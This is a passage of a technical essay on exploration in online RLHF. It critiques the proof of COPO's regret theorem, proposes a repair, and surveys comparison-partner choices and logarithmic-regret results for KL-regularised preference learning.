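The proof of Theorem 3 starts by summing Theorem 2 over the rounds. Along the way it switches from a design matrix averaged over comparisons to one summed over them, but this is harmless because the final radius is correct for the summed matrix. The problem is in how the proof applies the elliptical potential lemma. Bai and colleagues state a corollary of the lemma in which a sum of two vectors, φ_j + ν_j, replaces the single vector φ_j. They explain that this covers feature differences, since ν_j can be minus the features of the losing response. The corollary is correct if the same combined vector appears in the width and in the matrix update. But the lemma does not cover the proof of Theorem 3, where the width contains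 μ(π_t), the average features of one policy, while the matrix is updated with the difference between the features of two sampled responses.

The version in the ICLR 2025 proceedings, as Bai and colleagues published it, contains the same theorems and the same proof.

### A check with three responses

For our own calculation, we use one prompt with three responses, one-hot features and λ = 4. Each comparison of two different responses contributes a difference such as (1, −1, 0), whose entries sum to zero, so it is orthogonal to the all-ones vector (1, 1, 1). The design matrix therefore multiplies this vector by 4, however many comparisons the learner collects.

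A policy's average feature vector lists the probabilities of its three responses, which sum to 1. This vector is the sum of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and a remainder whose entries sum to zero. The two parts stay orthogonal under V⁻¹, so their contributions to the squared width add. The first part has squared length 1/3 and contributes (1/3)/4 = 1/12. Each squared bonus, without the factor ρ, is therefore at least 1/12 in every round, whatever the policy and the data.

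After 1,000 rounds the squared bonuses add up to at least 83, but the upper bound claimed in the proof is 2d log(1 + 4T/(dλ)) = 6 log(334.3), or about 35. The claimed bound fails from round 342 onwards, and the gap keeps growing because the lower bound is linear in T while the claimed bound is logarithmic. One-hot features are not unusual here, since Bai and colleagues use them to turn the bonus into a count.

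The proof as written therefore does not establish Theorem 3. The theorem may still be true, because regret can be small even when an upper bound on it is large. In this example, the only thing the data do not determine is a constant common to all the rewards, which does not affect any decision.

COPO requires the entries of θ to sum to zero, so θ̂ − θ⋆ has no component along the all-ones vector. The learner could therefore subtract (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) from the average features before measuring their width, but the published bonus and proof do not include this step. The subtraction would also be insufficient when there are several prompts, because each prompt has its own undetermined constant and the constraint removes only one.

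For example, suppose there are two prompts, with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and each has two responses with one-hot features. The vector (1, 1, −1, −1) satisfies the constraint but is orthogonal to every difference between responses to the same prompt. Each squared bonus is then at least 1/64, so the squared bonuses sum to at least 156 after 10,000 rounds, which exceeds the claimed upper bound of about 63.

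### A case in which the stated bound fails

Whether a better proof could establish Theorem 3 depends on how the learner collects its pairs. In the protocol Bai and colleagues give with the proof, both responses come from the current policy. If that policy nearly always produces the same response, the two features nearly always cancel and the comparison then yields no information, even though μ(π_t) is far from zero.

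Xie and colleagues give an example of a response that greedy sampling almost never finds. The version here, adapted to this protocol, is again our own. Response A has a reward of 1/4 and response B has a reward of −1/4, so θ⋆ sums to zero. The features are one-hot and λ = 4. The reference policy produces A with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)). Until A appears, every comparison pairs B with itself, the design matrix stays at 4I and every θ fits the data equally well. We take θ̂ = 0.

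For a policy that produces A with probability p, the bonus is then (ρ/2)√(p² + (1 − p)²). Swapping p and 1 − p in a policy that favours A gives one that favours B, with the same bonus and a smaller KL penalty. Among policies that favour B, raising p above ε lowers the bonus and increases the penalty, so the optimistic policy produces A with probability at most ε. Restricting θ to vectors that sum to zero does not help, because the learner can still be as optimistic about B as about A.

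As in the original example, A has at least about a 37% chance of not appearing in the first T = 1/(2ε) rounds, and in that case the regret is about 3T/8. Under Theorem 3, regret exceeds the bound with probability at most δ, and the bound does not depend on β. With δ = 0.05 and a limit of 1/2 on the length of θ, the theorem holds only if C₁ is at least 2.6 when β = 0.01 and at least about 900 when β = 0.005. The required value grows without limit as β shrinks, so no absolute constant is large enough, and Theorem 3 is false as stated under this protocol.

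The conclusion depends on how the learner resolves ties. If its initial estimate happened to favour A, the learner would choose A at once, but the theorem does not require such an estimate. Bai and colleagues specify that the learner takes all minimisers if there is more than one. If this means taking the union of their confidence sets, the rule treats A and B alike and the outcome is the same. The example does not rule out a bound whose constant depends on β. It also applies only to the protocol in the proof, since the version of COPO for language models forms its pairs differently.

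### Repairing the proof

The bonus and the data have to refer to the same feature difference. One way to ensure this is to fix a comparison partner ν_t before optimising the policy for round t, and to define

v(π) = μ(π) − μ(ν_t).

The learner chooses the policy π_t that maximises ⟨θ̂, v(π)⟩ + ρ‖v(π)‖_{V⁻¹} minus the usual KL penalty, then draws one response from π_t and the other from ν_t. Subtracting ν_t's average reward lowers every policy's value by the same amount, so it changes neither the best policy nor the regret. The first half of the proof still holds with v in place of μ, and the gap in round t is at most 2ρ‖v(π_t)‖_{V⁻¹}.

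Established dueling-bandit algorithms already use feature differences. The algorithm of Bengs and colleagues chooses the second response to maximise an estimated reward plus a multiple of the width of its feature difference from the first, and updates the matrix with the same kind of difference. According to Li and colleagues, algorithms based on upper confidence bounds often select responses with a bonus of this form.

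In the two-response example, the bonus leads the learner to try A in the first round. With the reference policy as partner, a policy that always produces A has a feature difference of almost exactly (1, −1), whose width is about 0.71. The radius ρ is at least 2B√λ = 2, so the bonus is at least 1.4, while the KL penalty for switching to A is only 1/8. A policy that stays with B differs little from its partner and receives almost no bonus.

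One mismatch remains. The bonus uses the expected difference v_t = v(π_t), but the matrix gains z_t z_tᵀ, where z_t is the difference between the two responses that the learner happened to draw. The average of z_t over possible draws is v_t. A squared length is a convex function, so Jensen's inequality gives

‖v_t‖²_{V_{t−1}⁻¹} ≤ E[‖z_t‖²_{V_{t−1}⁻¹} | earlier rounds].

The potential lemma controls the sum of the sampled squared widths, whereas the regret bound needs the sum of their conditional expectations. Because λ = 4 keeps each squared width between 0 and 1, a standard martingale argument shows that the two sums cannot differ much. For any random X in that range, E[e^(−X)] ≤ exp(−(1 − 1/e)E[X]). Applying this in each round shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

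Σ_t ‖v_t‖²_{V_{t−1}⁻¹} ≤ 1.6 · (2d log(1 + 4T/(dλ)) + log(1/δ)).

Combining this with the gap bound gives a regret of order d√T/γ, up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The repair recovers the rate in Theorem 3, but for a changed algorithm in which the bonus measures distance from a partner policy that also supplies the second response. The partner cannot be π_t, because v would then be zero for every policy and the bonus would disappear.

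Bai and colleagues also state that collecting k pairs per round divides the regret bound by √k. Each round then adds a sum of k outer products to the matrix, which the ordinary potential lemma does not cover. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2020) proves a generalised lemma for such updates. With λ at least 4k, this lemma reduces the repaired algorithm's bound on the sum of widths by a factor of √k, apart from logarithmic factors. But ρ contains the term 2B√λ, so a larger λ also enlarges the confidence set, and only the part of the regret bound that comes from noisy answers shrinks by the full √k.

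## Choosing which two responses to compare

The repaired proof works with any comparison partner that the learner fixes before optimising its policy, but some partners make the comparison much more informative than others. The partner affects the direction of the feature difference z, and so which reward differences the learner gets information about. It also affects the reward gap, and a larger gap makes the answer more predictable and so less informative. Comparing a response with one whose reward is lower by 10 yields about 5,500 times less information than comparing it with one of equal reward.

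### Both responses from the current policy

The simplest rule is to draw both responses from π_t, as online DPO and the protocol in COPO's proof do. For a single prompt, the expected value of zzᵀ is then twice the covariance matrix of the features under π_t. This covariance shrinks to zero as the policy concentrates on one response, which can happen early when β is small. Until then, the comparisons mostly measure differences among responses that already have high probability under the policy.

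Adding optimism does not solve this problem. In each round, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), an algorithm by Cen and colleagues, chooses the reward function that maximises the log-likelihood of the comparisons plus α times the best KL-regularised value attainable under that reward, where α > 0 sets the strength of the optimism. Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined, so VPO measures value relative to the average reward of a fixed calibration policy. It then draws both responses from the optimal policy for the chosen reward.

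Li and Yan prove that VPO can fail for a very long time. Their example has no prompt and three responses: A with reward 1, and B and C with reward 0. The reference policy is uniform, the calibration policy produces A more than half the time, and the learner considers all rewards between 0 and r_max. If r_max/β is at least 3, then for every α, with probability at least 4/(9e) (about 16%), the gap is at least 1/2 in every round from the second up to round exp(r_max/β)/2. This upper limit is about 11,000 rounds when r_max/β = 10, and more than 10⁴³ when r_max = 1 and β = 0.01.

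The failure begins if neither draw in the first round is A, which has probability 4/9. The data then concern only the difference between B and C, so VPO can give A any reward. Its objective is highest when A has reward 0 and the better of B and C has reward r_max, because a low reward for A lowers the calibration average that VPO subtracts. The resulting policy produces A with probability at most 1/(2 + exp(r_max/β)), about 1 in 22,000 when r_max/β = 10. The next comparison therefore almost certainly leaves A out again, and the data still include no comparison with A. Over 11,000 rounds, the chance that all of the roughly 22,000 draws miss A is about 1/e.

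In Xie and colleagues' two-response example, the good response went undiscovered because the reference policy hardly ever produced it. Here the reference policy produces A a third of the time, but VPO's optimism suppresses it. VPO is optimistic about how much better the other two responses might be than A, yet it keeps comparing those two with each other instead of with A. The example requires a calibration policy that already favours the best response, so it shows that the sampling rule permits this behaviour, not that it is usual for VPO.

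### A fixed partner

Drawing the second response from the calibration policy would fix the mismatch, because each comparison would then measure the difference the learner is optimistic about. Li and Yan interpret XPO, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, as a method that does this, using the reference policy as the calibration policy. Xiong and colleagues also prove a guarantee for drawing the second response from the reference policy, without any bonus, if an initial dataset already covers the feature difference between the best policy and the reference policy. Their result assumes that this dataset is about as large as the one collected online. They consider this realistic because Meta collected about 1.4 million online comparisons for Llama 2, nearly as many as it started with.

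Comparisons with a fixed partner give the learner little information if the partner is much worse than the responses the learner has to choose between. Li and Yan's second example has three responses, D, E and F, with rewards 0, r_max and r_max − 2. The reference policy produces D with probability 1 − 2/κ, and E and F with probability 1/κ each. If r_max = 10 and κ = 20,000, the partner is almost always D, which loses to E 99.995% of the time and to F 99.97% of the time. As long as D loses every comparison, the optimistic learner gives E and F the same estimated reward, r_max, and produces them equally often, although E's true reward is higher by 2.

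For β ≤ 1 and κ ≤ exp(r_max/β), Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, the gap stays at or above 0.01 from the second round up to round min{κ, exp(r_max)/2}. The bound of 0.01 is conservative. When the learner splits its probability between E and F and hardly ever produces D, the gap is 1 − β log 2 + β log(1 + e^(−2/β)), which is about 0.43 at β = 1 and close to 1 when β is small. The printed proof does not support the probability of 1/64, because it uses a reward of r_max − 1 for F instead of the example's r_max − 2. With the correct value, the same steps give only about 1/640. The correction does not shorten the period over which the learner can fail.

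This problem is more serious when κ is larger. After about κ rounds, the reference policy has probably supplied E or F as the partner, and a comparison between those two is informative. With κ = 100, the delay in the example is short. Li and Yan expect supervised fine-tuning, which trains the reference policy on human-written answers, to broadly align it with human preferences.

### The previous policy as partner

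In round t, Li and Yan's own algorithm draws one response from the learner's current policy, π_t, and the other from its partner, the previous policy π_{t−1}. It then refits the reward as VPO does, but with π_t as the calibration policy, and obtains π_{t+1} from the closed form. The new policy favours responses that might be much better than those of π_t, and the next round compares responses from these two policies. Because the partner improves along with the learner, the comparisons remain informative.

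In the proof, the gap in round t is at most a likelihood term plus the error in the estimated reward difference between π_t and π_{t−1}. That round's comparison is a noisy measurement of the same difference. With a linear reward and an ellipsoidal confidence set, this rule is the repaired algorithm with ν_t = π_{t−1}, so the bound of order d√T/γ applies, even with prompts. Li and Yan prove a bound without the exponential factor 1/γ, but only for a finite list of K responses, each with its own reward.

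When β = 0, their regret is of order √T times a polynomial in K and r_max. For positive β they need a condition on the reference policy. There must be numbers κ and τ, both at least 1, such that whenever one response's reward exceeds another's by log τ or more, the reference policy gives the better response at least 1/κ of the worse one's probability. The regret is then at most of order

(τ + κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))) · poly(K, r_max, log T).

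The exponent of T is 0.502 at β = 0.01, 0.524 at β = 0.1 and 2/3 at β = 1. The dependence on κ is mild when β is small. For κ = 1,000,000 and β = 0.01, κ^β is 1.15, whereas a fixed reference partner can leave the learner with a constant gap for up to κ rounds. Li and Yan conjecture that any algorithm without exponential dependence must have a slower rate than √T, but they do not prove such a lower bound.

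The result covers only bandits without prompts, and Li and Yan leave the extension to prompts open. The factor polynomial in K, the number of possible responses, is a larger obstacle for language models, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ responses of just 20 tokens.

### A second policy that seeks uncertainty

Xiong and colleagues separate learning a good policy from collecting good data. Their main agent, π¹, is the optimal policy for the maximum-likelihood reward, with no exploration bonus. A second policy, the enhancer, explores. They count only the main agent's gap, so the enhancer may produce poor responses if those responses are informative.

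Each round starts with a batch of m prompts and a new main agent fitted to all the data so far. Let w(π) be the uncertainty width of the feature difference between a policy π and the main agent, averaged over the prompts. The enhancer is the policy with the largest w(π) among those that satisfy

β · KL(π ‖ π¹) ≤ ρ · w(π),

where the KL divergence is also an average over the prompts and ρ is the radius of the confidence set. Moving away from the main agent has a cost, on the left, which must not exceed the possible gain on the right. The learner then takes one response to each prompt from each policy and asks annotators to compare them.

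The constraint keeps the best policy among the candidates. Since π¹ is optimal for the estimated reward, its estimated objective exceeds that of π⋆ by exactly β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π¹). Under the true reward, π⋆ is at least as good as π¹. Errors in the estimated reward must account for the whole discrepancy, and they can change the comparison of the two policies by at most ρ · w(π⋆). Therefore, with high probability,

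0 ≤ J(π⋆) − J(π¹) ≤ ρ · w(π⋆) − β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π¹).

The right side cannot be negative, so π⋆ satisfies the constraint. The enhancer has the largest width of any candidate, so ρ times its width bounds the main agent's gap. Comparing the two policies reduces that width, and the elliptical potential lemma limits how often it can be large. The learner therefore explores as systematically as an optimistic one, although the policy it would deploy is not optimistic.

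Xiong and colleagues prove that, with m = d/(γ²ε²) prompts per batch, at least one main agent has a gap of order ε after about d log d rounds. The total number of comparisons is of order d²/(γ²ε²), up to logarithmic factors, the same order that a regret of d√T/γ implies. If d = 10, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and all unspecified constants are 1, this is about 36 batches of 91,000 comparisons each. The learner also needs a validation set to identify the good main agent.

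For a neural network the width has no closed form, so Xiong and colleagues list practical substitutes. Anthropic compared versions of Claude from different training steps, and Meta also varied the sampling temperature for Llama 2. Another option is best-of-n sampling, in which the main agent generates n responses and the one with the highest reward-model score is kept. Its KL divergence from the main agent is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.2 for n = 8, so exploration stays close to the main agent. But best-of-n selects a response for its high estimated reward, which may not be uncertain.

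### Improving the partner in stages

The guarantees for a linear reward with an enhancer or a general fixed partner all contain the factor 1/γ, which enters when a proof converts preferences into rewards. The learner estimates win probabilities directly from comparisons, and an error of e in a win probability becomes an error of about e/σ′(g) in the reward difference, where g is the true difference. If g can be as large as the reward range R_max, which is 2B in the linear model, the conversion can multiply errors by about exp(R_max). Xie and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could avoid this exponential factor.

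Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, propose an algorithm called SE-POPO. It runs in stages, whose number is R_max rounded up, and each stage has a fixed partner policy. The first partner is the reference policy. Within a stage, the learner is optimistic about its win rate against the partner, whereas earlier methods are optimistic about reward. At the end of the stage, one of the stage's policies is chosen at random as the next partner.

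A poor partner is useful because the policy doesn't need to beat it by a wide margin. Suppose the best response has a reward 5 higher than the partner's and so wins 99.3% of the time. A policy whose win rate is 10 percentage points lower still wins 89.3% of the time, and a single response with that win rate would have a reward 2.1 higher than the partner's. Each stage can therefore raise the partner's reward by a constant amount without measuring large reward differences accurately. By the last stage, the partner is good enough that comparisons with it can distinguish good responses from the best.

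A lemma makes the final step precise. If a response y has a reward at most 1 higher than the partner's response y′, then

r⋆(x,y⋆) − r⋆(x,y) ≤ 20 R_max · [P(y⋆ preferred to y′ | x) − P(y preferred to y′ | x)],

where y⋆ is the best response. Within this range, converting a shortfall in win rate into a shortfall in reward costs a factor linear in R_max.

The number of comparisons needed for a gap of ε is of order d · R_max⁷ · log|ℛ|/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions. The factor R_max⁷ is large but, apart from constants, smaller than the exp(2R_max) implied by 1/γ² when R_max is above about 6.6. At R_max = 10, the two are 10 million and 485 million. The theorem assumes that the preference probability is linear in features of the pair, whereas a linear reward makes that probability a sigmoid of a linear function. It also measures the gap in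 reward alone and requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T. For these reasons, it is not a sharper version of the linear-reward result. Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to more general preference models with a broader complexity measure.

Chen and colleagues train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model supplying the preferences in place of people. On new prompts from the training distribution, the final SE-POPO model has a win rate of 73.3%, against 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated benchmark that here corrects for response length, SE-POPO scores 40.1, XPO 38.2 and iterative DPO 36.1. SE-POPO leads on both, but by less than a percentage point on the new prompts, which are the data closest to the theory. The version they run drops part of the bonus to avoid slow sampling during training, and they suspect that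 this encourages longer responses. The experiments do not vary the reward range, so they do not test the improved dependence on R_max.

A separate experiment uses iterative DPO without a bonus to compare drawing the second response from the current policy with drawing it from the reference policy. The choice makes almost no difference after the second round, when the trained model beats the base model 87.0% of the time with the current policy and 86.8% with the reference policy. After the third round, the figures are 91.2% and 89.4%. The printed average rewards for the third round are higher with the reference policy, but they contradict Chen and colleagues' own description and look swapped. The result fits their argument that a model soon stops learning from comparisons with a policy it nearly always beats. It also suggests that drawing both responses from the current policy can work reasonably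 well over a few large batches, despite the worst case for VPO.

### Choosing prompts and skipping comparisons

Developers usually control which prompts annotators see, so a learner can choose the prompts as well as the responses. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) shows how picking prompts uniformly at random can fail. Its example has N prompts, two responses per prompt, and two features. The first response's features minus the second's are (1, 0) for every prompt but one, and (−1/2, √3/2) for the remaining prompt. The true parameter is α(1/2, √3/2), so the first response is better by α/2 on every prompt.

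A learner that samples far fewer than N prompts will probably miss the exceptional one. If annotators prefer the better response every time, the maximum-likelihood estimate of length at most α is (α, 0). This estimate ranks the responses correctly on the ordinary prompts but incorrectly on the exceptional one, where the learner loses α/2 in reward. Das and colleagues set α = 2 log(N − 1), so that the failure has probability at least 1 − 2T/N after T comparisons. With N = 10,000 and T = 500, the learner loses 9.2 in reward on that prompt with probability at least 90%.

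The example depends on measuring performance by the worst prompt. Uniform sampling loses only about 0.0009 under the objective J, which averages over all 10,000 prompts. The argument matters more for rare prompts where a wrong answer has serious consequences.

Their algorithm, active preference optimization (APO), computes an uncertainty width for every combination of a prompt and two responses, then selects the one with the largest width for comparison. In the example, after one comparison on an ordinary prompt, the exceptional prompt has the larger width, so APO selects it by the second round at the latest. After T comparisons, APO's gap on the worst prompt is of order 1/√T. APO also weights each past comparison by the estimated slope of the sigmoid, which Das and colleagues use to reduce the dependence from the factor that corresponds to 1/γ to the square root of that factor. In tests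 with GPT-2 on film reviews and Gemma-2b on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, they report better results with APO than with uniform sampling.

Choosing the widest pair has a long history in statistics. In the regret proof, each comparison multiplies the determinant of the design matrix by 1 plus the pair's squared width, so the widest pair increases the determinant the most. D-optimal design aims to maximise this determinant, and several recent papers have adapted it to preference collection, according to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026). These rules are designed to gather information about every reward difference, including differences between responses that no good policy would produce. That is reasonable for a short list of candidate responses, but most strings a language model could generate are useless, and learning their exact ranking would waste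 comparisons.

A learner can also reduce the number of comparisons it requests by skipping those whose answers it can already predict. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) pairs a uniformly random response with the one that looks best under an optimistic estimate. The learner asks for a preference only if the width of the pair exceeds a threshold Γ. The analysis assumes a minimum gap Δ > 0, meaning every response to every prompt is either optimal or worse than optimal by at least Δ.

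The threshold Γ satisfies 2ρΓ < Δ. When the width is at most Γ, the optimistic choice falls short of the best response by at most 2ρΓ. No suboptimal response is that close to the best, so the choice must be optimal and the learner incurs no regret by not querying. When the learner does query, the squared width exceeds Γ², and the potential lemma limits how often this happens. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order d²/Δ and the number of queries is of order d²/Δ², and neither grows with T.

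Both bounds omit a factor of 1/γ² that appears in the proof. This factor matters when the partner is uniformly random, because for a language model such a partner would be a random string of tokens, which loses to almost any sensible answer. The assumption on Δ is also strong, because many prompts have several answers of nearly equal quality and Δ is the smallest gap over all of them. The learner must also know Δ in advance or search for a suitable value.

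The practical version, ADPO, replaces the width with the absolute difference between DPO's implicit rewards for the two responses. If the difference is large, ADPO trains on the model's own predicted label, and otherwise it uses an annotator's label. A small difference means that the model predicts a nearly even preference, which can happen even when there is plenty of data. If annotators had already compared two equally good responses a thousand times, ADPO would still send the pair to an annotator. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover this version.

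On a 7-billion-parameter model, ADPO averaged 59.01 over six benchmarks with about 32,000 labels, and DPO averaged 58.66 with 62,000. ADPO's advantage comes entirely from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, and its average on the other five is 0.3 points lower than DPO's. The predicted labels also contribute more than the selection of queries. When Ji and colleagues discarded the confident pairs instead of training on predicted labels for them, the best average was 58.50, with 43,000 labels.

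## When the KL penalty makes a bonus unnecessary

The proof of √T regret does not use the KL penalty, which cancels out of the gap. But the penalty keeps the best policy random, so a learner goes on sampling a range of responses even without an exploration bonus. It also reduces the regret caused by small errors in the estimated reward. Together these effects can reduce regret from order √T to order log T, even with greedy sampling. However, the constant in front of log T can grow exponentially as β shrinks.

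Except where another range appears, the results below assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Why small reward errors cost little

Take one prompt and two responses, A and B. The reference policy produces A with probability q, and A's true reward exceeds B's by g. By the closed form, the best policy produces A with probability

p⋆ = σ(log(q/(1−q)) + g/β).

A learner that estimates the reward difference as g + e uses the same formula with g + e in place of g, and its gap is β times the KL divergence from its policy to the best one. A second-order Taylor expansion of that divergence gives p(1−p)/2 times the squared difference in log-odds, for some p between the two policies' probabilities of A. The log-odds differ by e/β, so

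J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = β · ½p(1−p)(e/β)² = p(1−p)e²/(2β) ≤ e²/(8β).

The loss is quadratic in the error because π⋆ maximizes a smooth objective, so small deviations from it reduce the objective very little. Without the penalty, the learner would commit to whichever response looked better, and a wrong choice would lose the whole reward difference. The loss is also never more than |e|, so the quadratic bound only helps when the error is below 8β. For an error of 0.1, the quadratic bound is 0.00125 at β = 1 but 0.0625 at β = 0.02.

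Suppose every round supplies a comparison of A with B, and the two have nearly equal rewards. After t comparisons, the squared error is about 4/t on average, so the gap is at most about 1/(2βt). Since the sum of 1/t grows like log T, total regret is at most about log(T)/(2β). If the loss were equal to the error instead, it would be about 2/√t per round and 4√T in total. After 10,000 rounds, this linear loss would total about 400, while the bound for the quadratic loss is about 4.6 at β = 1 and 230 at β = 0.02.

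The same expansion works for any number of prompts and responses. If r̂ is the estimated reward, then

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = (1/(2β)) · E_x[Var_π′(r̂ − r⋆)],

where π′ is the optimal policy for some reward between r̂ and r⋆. The variance ignores the constant for each prompt that comparisons leave undetermined. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, introduced this type of decomposition to the analysis of RLHF. They print it as an equality with 1/β in place of 1/(2β), which is too large by a factor of two for small errors, but their proof only needs the upper bound.

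The formula measures the error under π′, but π′ did not collect the data. The results that follow differ mainly in how they relate the error on the data to the error under π′.

### Two stages of sampling

Zhao and colleagues use a two-stage procedure with no bonus. The learner first collects m comparisons of responses from the reference policy, fits a reward and computes the optimal policy for it. It then collects n more comparisons with that policy and refits the reward to all the data. If m is large enough to bring both reward estimates within β of the truth at every response, π′ gives no response more than e⁴ times the probability it had under the policy used in the second stage. The error on the second batch therefore controls the gap.

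For a gap of order ε, the two stages need

m of order D²/β² and n of order 1/(βε),

apart from the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards and a factor e^B for rewards between 0 and B. The factor e^B comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid and does not involve β. The coverage coefficient D² is the largest squared error a candidate reward can have at a single response, relative to its average squared error under the reference policy. (For comparisons, the definition first removes a constant for each prompt.) With a linear reward, D² is of order d if the reference policy covers all directions of feature space well, and much larger if it neglects some of them.

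Earlier analyses needed on the order of 1/ε² comparisons to reach a gap of ε. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε², so the KL penalty speeds up learning only when ε is below β. At β = 0.02 and ε = 0.002, 1/(βε) is 25,000 and 1/ε² is 250,000. The first stage adds 2,500 · D², which is another 25,000 if D² = 10.

### Logarithmic regret with a bonus

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses an optimistic learner that observes rewards directly. Its proof uses a benefit of optimism that the √T analysis does not. With a large enough bonus, the estimated reward is never below the true reward. Moving from the true reward towards the estimate then shifts probability to the responses with the largest overestimates, so the average squared error under the corresponding policy increases until it reaches its maximum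 at π_t, the learner's own policy, which collects the data. The error under any intermediate policy π′ is therefore at most the error under π_t, with no conversion factor.

The gap in each round is then at most 1/β times an average squared confidence width. In the √T proof, the √T came from converting a sum of widths into a sum of squared widths. Here the widths are already squared, so the elliptical potential lemma applies directly and gives a bound logarithmic in T.

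For rewards that are not linear, a complexity measure called the eluder dimension replaces the potential lemma. Russo and Van Roy introduced the concept in 2013. The version in these papers starts with two candidate rewards, r₁ and r₂, and lets δ_t be the amount by which they disagree about the reward difference of the pair in round t. The uncertainty of the new pair is

U_t² = max over r₁, r₂ of δ_t² / (λ + δ₁² + … + δ_{t−1}²).

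U_t is large if two candidates agree on all the earlier pairs but disagree on the new one. The eluder dimension, d_E, is the largest possible sum of min{1, U_t²} across T rounds, over all sequences of prompts and pairs. With direct rewards, single responses replace pairs.

For a linear reward, U_t is at most the uncertainty width of the feature difference, so d_E is of order d log T. For other reward classes, d_E can be far larger. Suppose there are a million responses and a million candidate rewards, each of which gives a reward of 1 to a different response and 0 to the rest. The logarithm of the number of candidates is about 14, but d_E is close to a million, because each untried response could still be the one with reward 1.

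With N candidate rewards, the optimistic learner's regret is at most of order d_E log(NT/δ)/β, with probability at least 1 − δ. In the linear case, d_E and log N are both roughly proportional to d, so this bound is about d²/β, compared with d√T for the earlier one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds d²/β². With β = 0.02, that threshold is 250,000 rounds for 10 features and about 42 billion for 4,096 features. The second figure is about 30,000 times the number of online comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2.

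*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds on regret for the setting with no prompts, K responses and direct rewards. Its optimistic learner has regret of order (K/β) log² T when T is at least K/β², and of order √(KT log T) for smaller T. The corresponding lower bounds are (K/β) log(β²T/K) and √(KT), up to a factor of log K in the second. The general bound would give K²/β in this setting, because both d_E and log N grow with K. Using a separate confidence interval for each response removes one factor of K.

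The lower bound uses a uniform reference policy and K/2 responses whose rewards are 1/2 + Δ or 1/2 − Δ. After t rounds, a learner has seen each response about t/K times and cannot reliably tell the two cases apart if Δ is about √(K/t). Each mistake adds about Δ²/(βK) to the regret, since the penalty keeps every response's probability near 1/K. The number of mistakes is a constant fraction of K, so together they add about Δ²/β, or K/(βt), and summing over t makes the bound logarithmic in T. In simulations with four responses and a million rounds, regret without a penalty grew like √T. With a penalty, regret eventually grew more slowly, and the slowdown began sooner for larger β.

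Ji, Zhao and colleagues also warn that logarithmic regret on J does not guarantee low regret in reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, the policy that maximizes J at β = 1 picks the better one only 52.5% of the time. A learner using this policy from the start would have no regret on J but lose an average of 0.0475 in reward per round.

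Some other divergences also give logarithmic regret when used in place of the KL divergence. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses an f-divergence, the average of f(π/π_ref) over the reference policy for a convex function f. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives the usual KL penalty. The paper's theorem requires the slope of f to be invertible and undefined at zero, which ensures that the best policy gives every response some probability. The forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences meet these conditions, but total variation and the plain chi-squared divergence do not. When the conditions hold, an optimistic learner that compares responses from π_t and π_{t−1} has regret of order C · d_E log(NT/δ)/β.

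The constant C is the largest value of 1/(x f″(x)) over the likelihood ratios x that optimal policies can have. For the usual KL penalty, C is 1. Adding a chi-squared term, (x − 1)², changes the expression to 1/(1 + 2x), so C is below 1 but close to it if an optimal policy nearly suppresses some response. For forward KL, the expression equals x. If one response has reward 1, the others have reward 0, and the reference policy produces the good one with probability one in a million, then x reaches about 980,000 at β = 0.02. The choice of divergence can therefore change the bound greatly, even though the dependence on T is the same.

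Wu, Shi and colleagues also propose a sampler without a bonus, which favours responses whose probability is most sensitive to errors in the reward. With a KL penalty, the main part of this rule reduces to drawing both responses from the current policy. The sampler's guarantee, a gap of order 1/T, is asymptotic, with no bound on how many comparisons are needed before it applies.

### Logarithmic regret without a bonus

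Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study a learner that draws one response from the optimal policy for its current reward estimate and the other from the reference policy. Their analysis starts from the closed form of the optimal policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, both exp(r/β) and the normalising sum Z(x) lie between 1 and e^(1/β). Every policy that could be optimal therefore gives each response a probability between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. At β = 1 these limits are 0.37 and 2.7, so no candidate policy is far from the reference policy, and data from any candidate help evaluate all the others.

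Wu, Yang and colleagues prove that the greedy learner's regret is of order d_E log(NT/δ), times a factor that depends only on β. Their theorem gives this factor as e^(1/β), but Ji, Zhao and colleagues report it as e^(2/β)/β, as do Wang, Hong and Wang in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (September 2026). Wu, Yang and colleagues also cover general preferences, in which A may beat B, B beat C and C beat A, so that no reward explains the choices. The target is then the equilibrium of a game between two policies, and Wang, Hong and Wang report that the factor in the full proof rises to e^(3/β)/β + e^(9/β)/β³.

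Wang and colleagues remove the eluder dimension. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they show that the same greedy learner has regret of order

(e^(2/β)/β) · log T · log(NT/δ).

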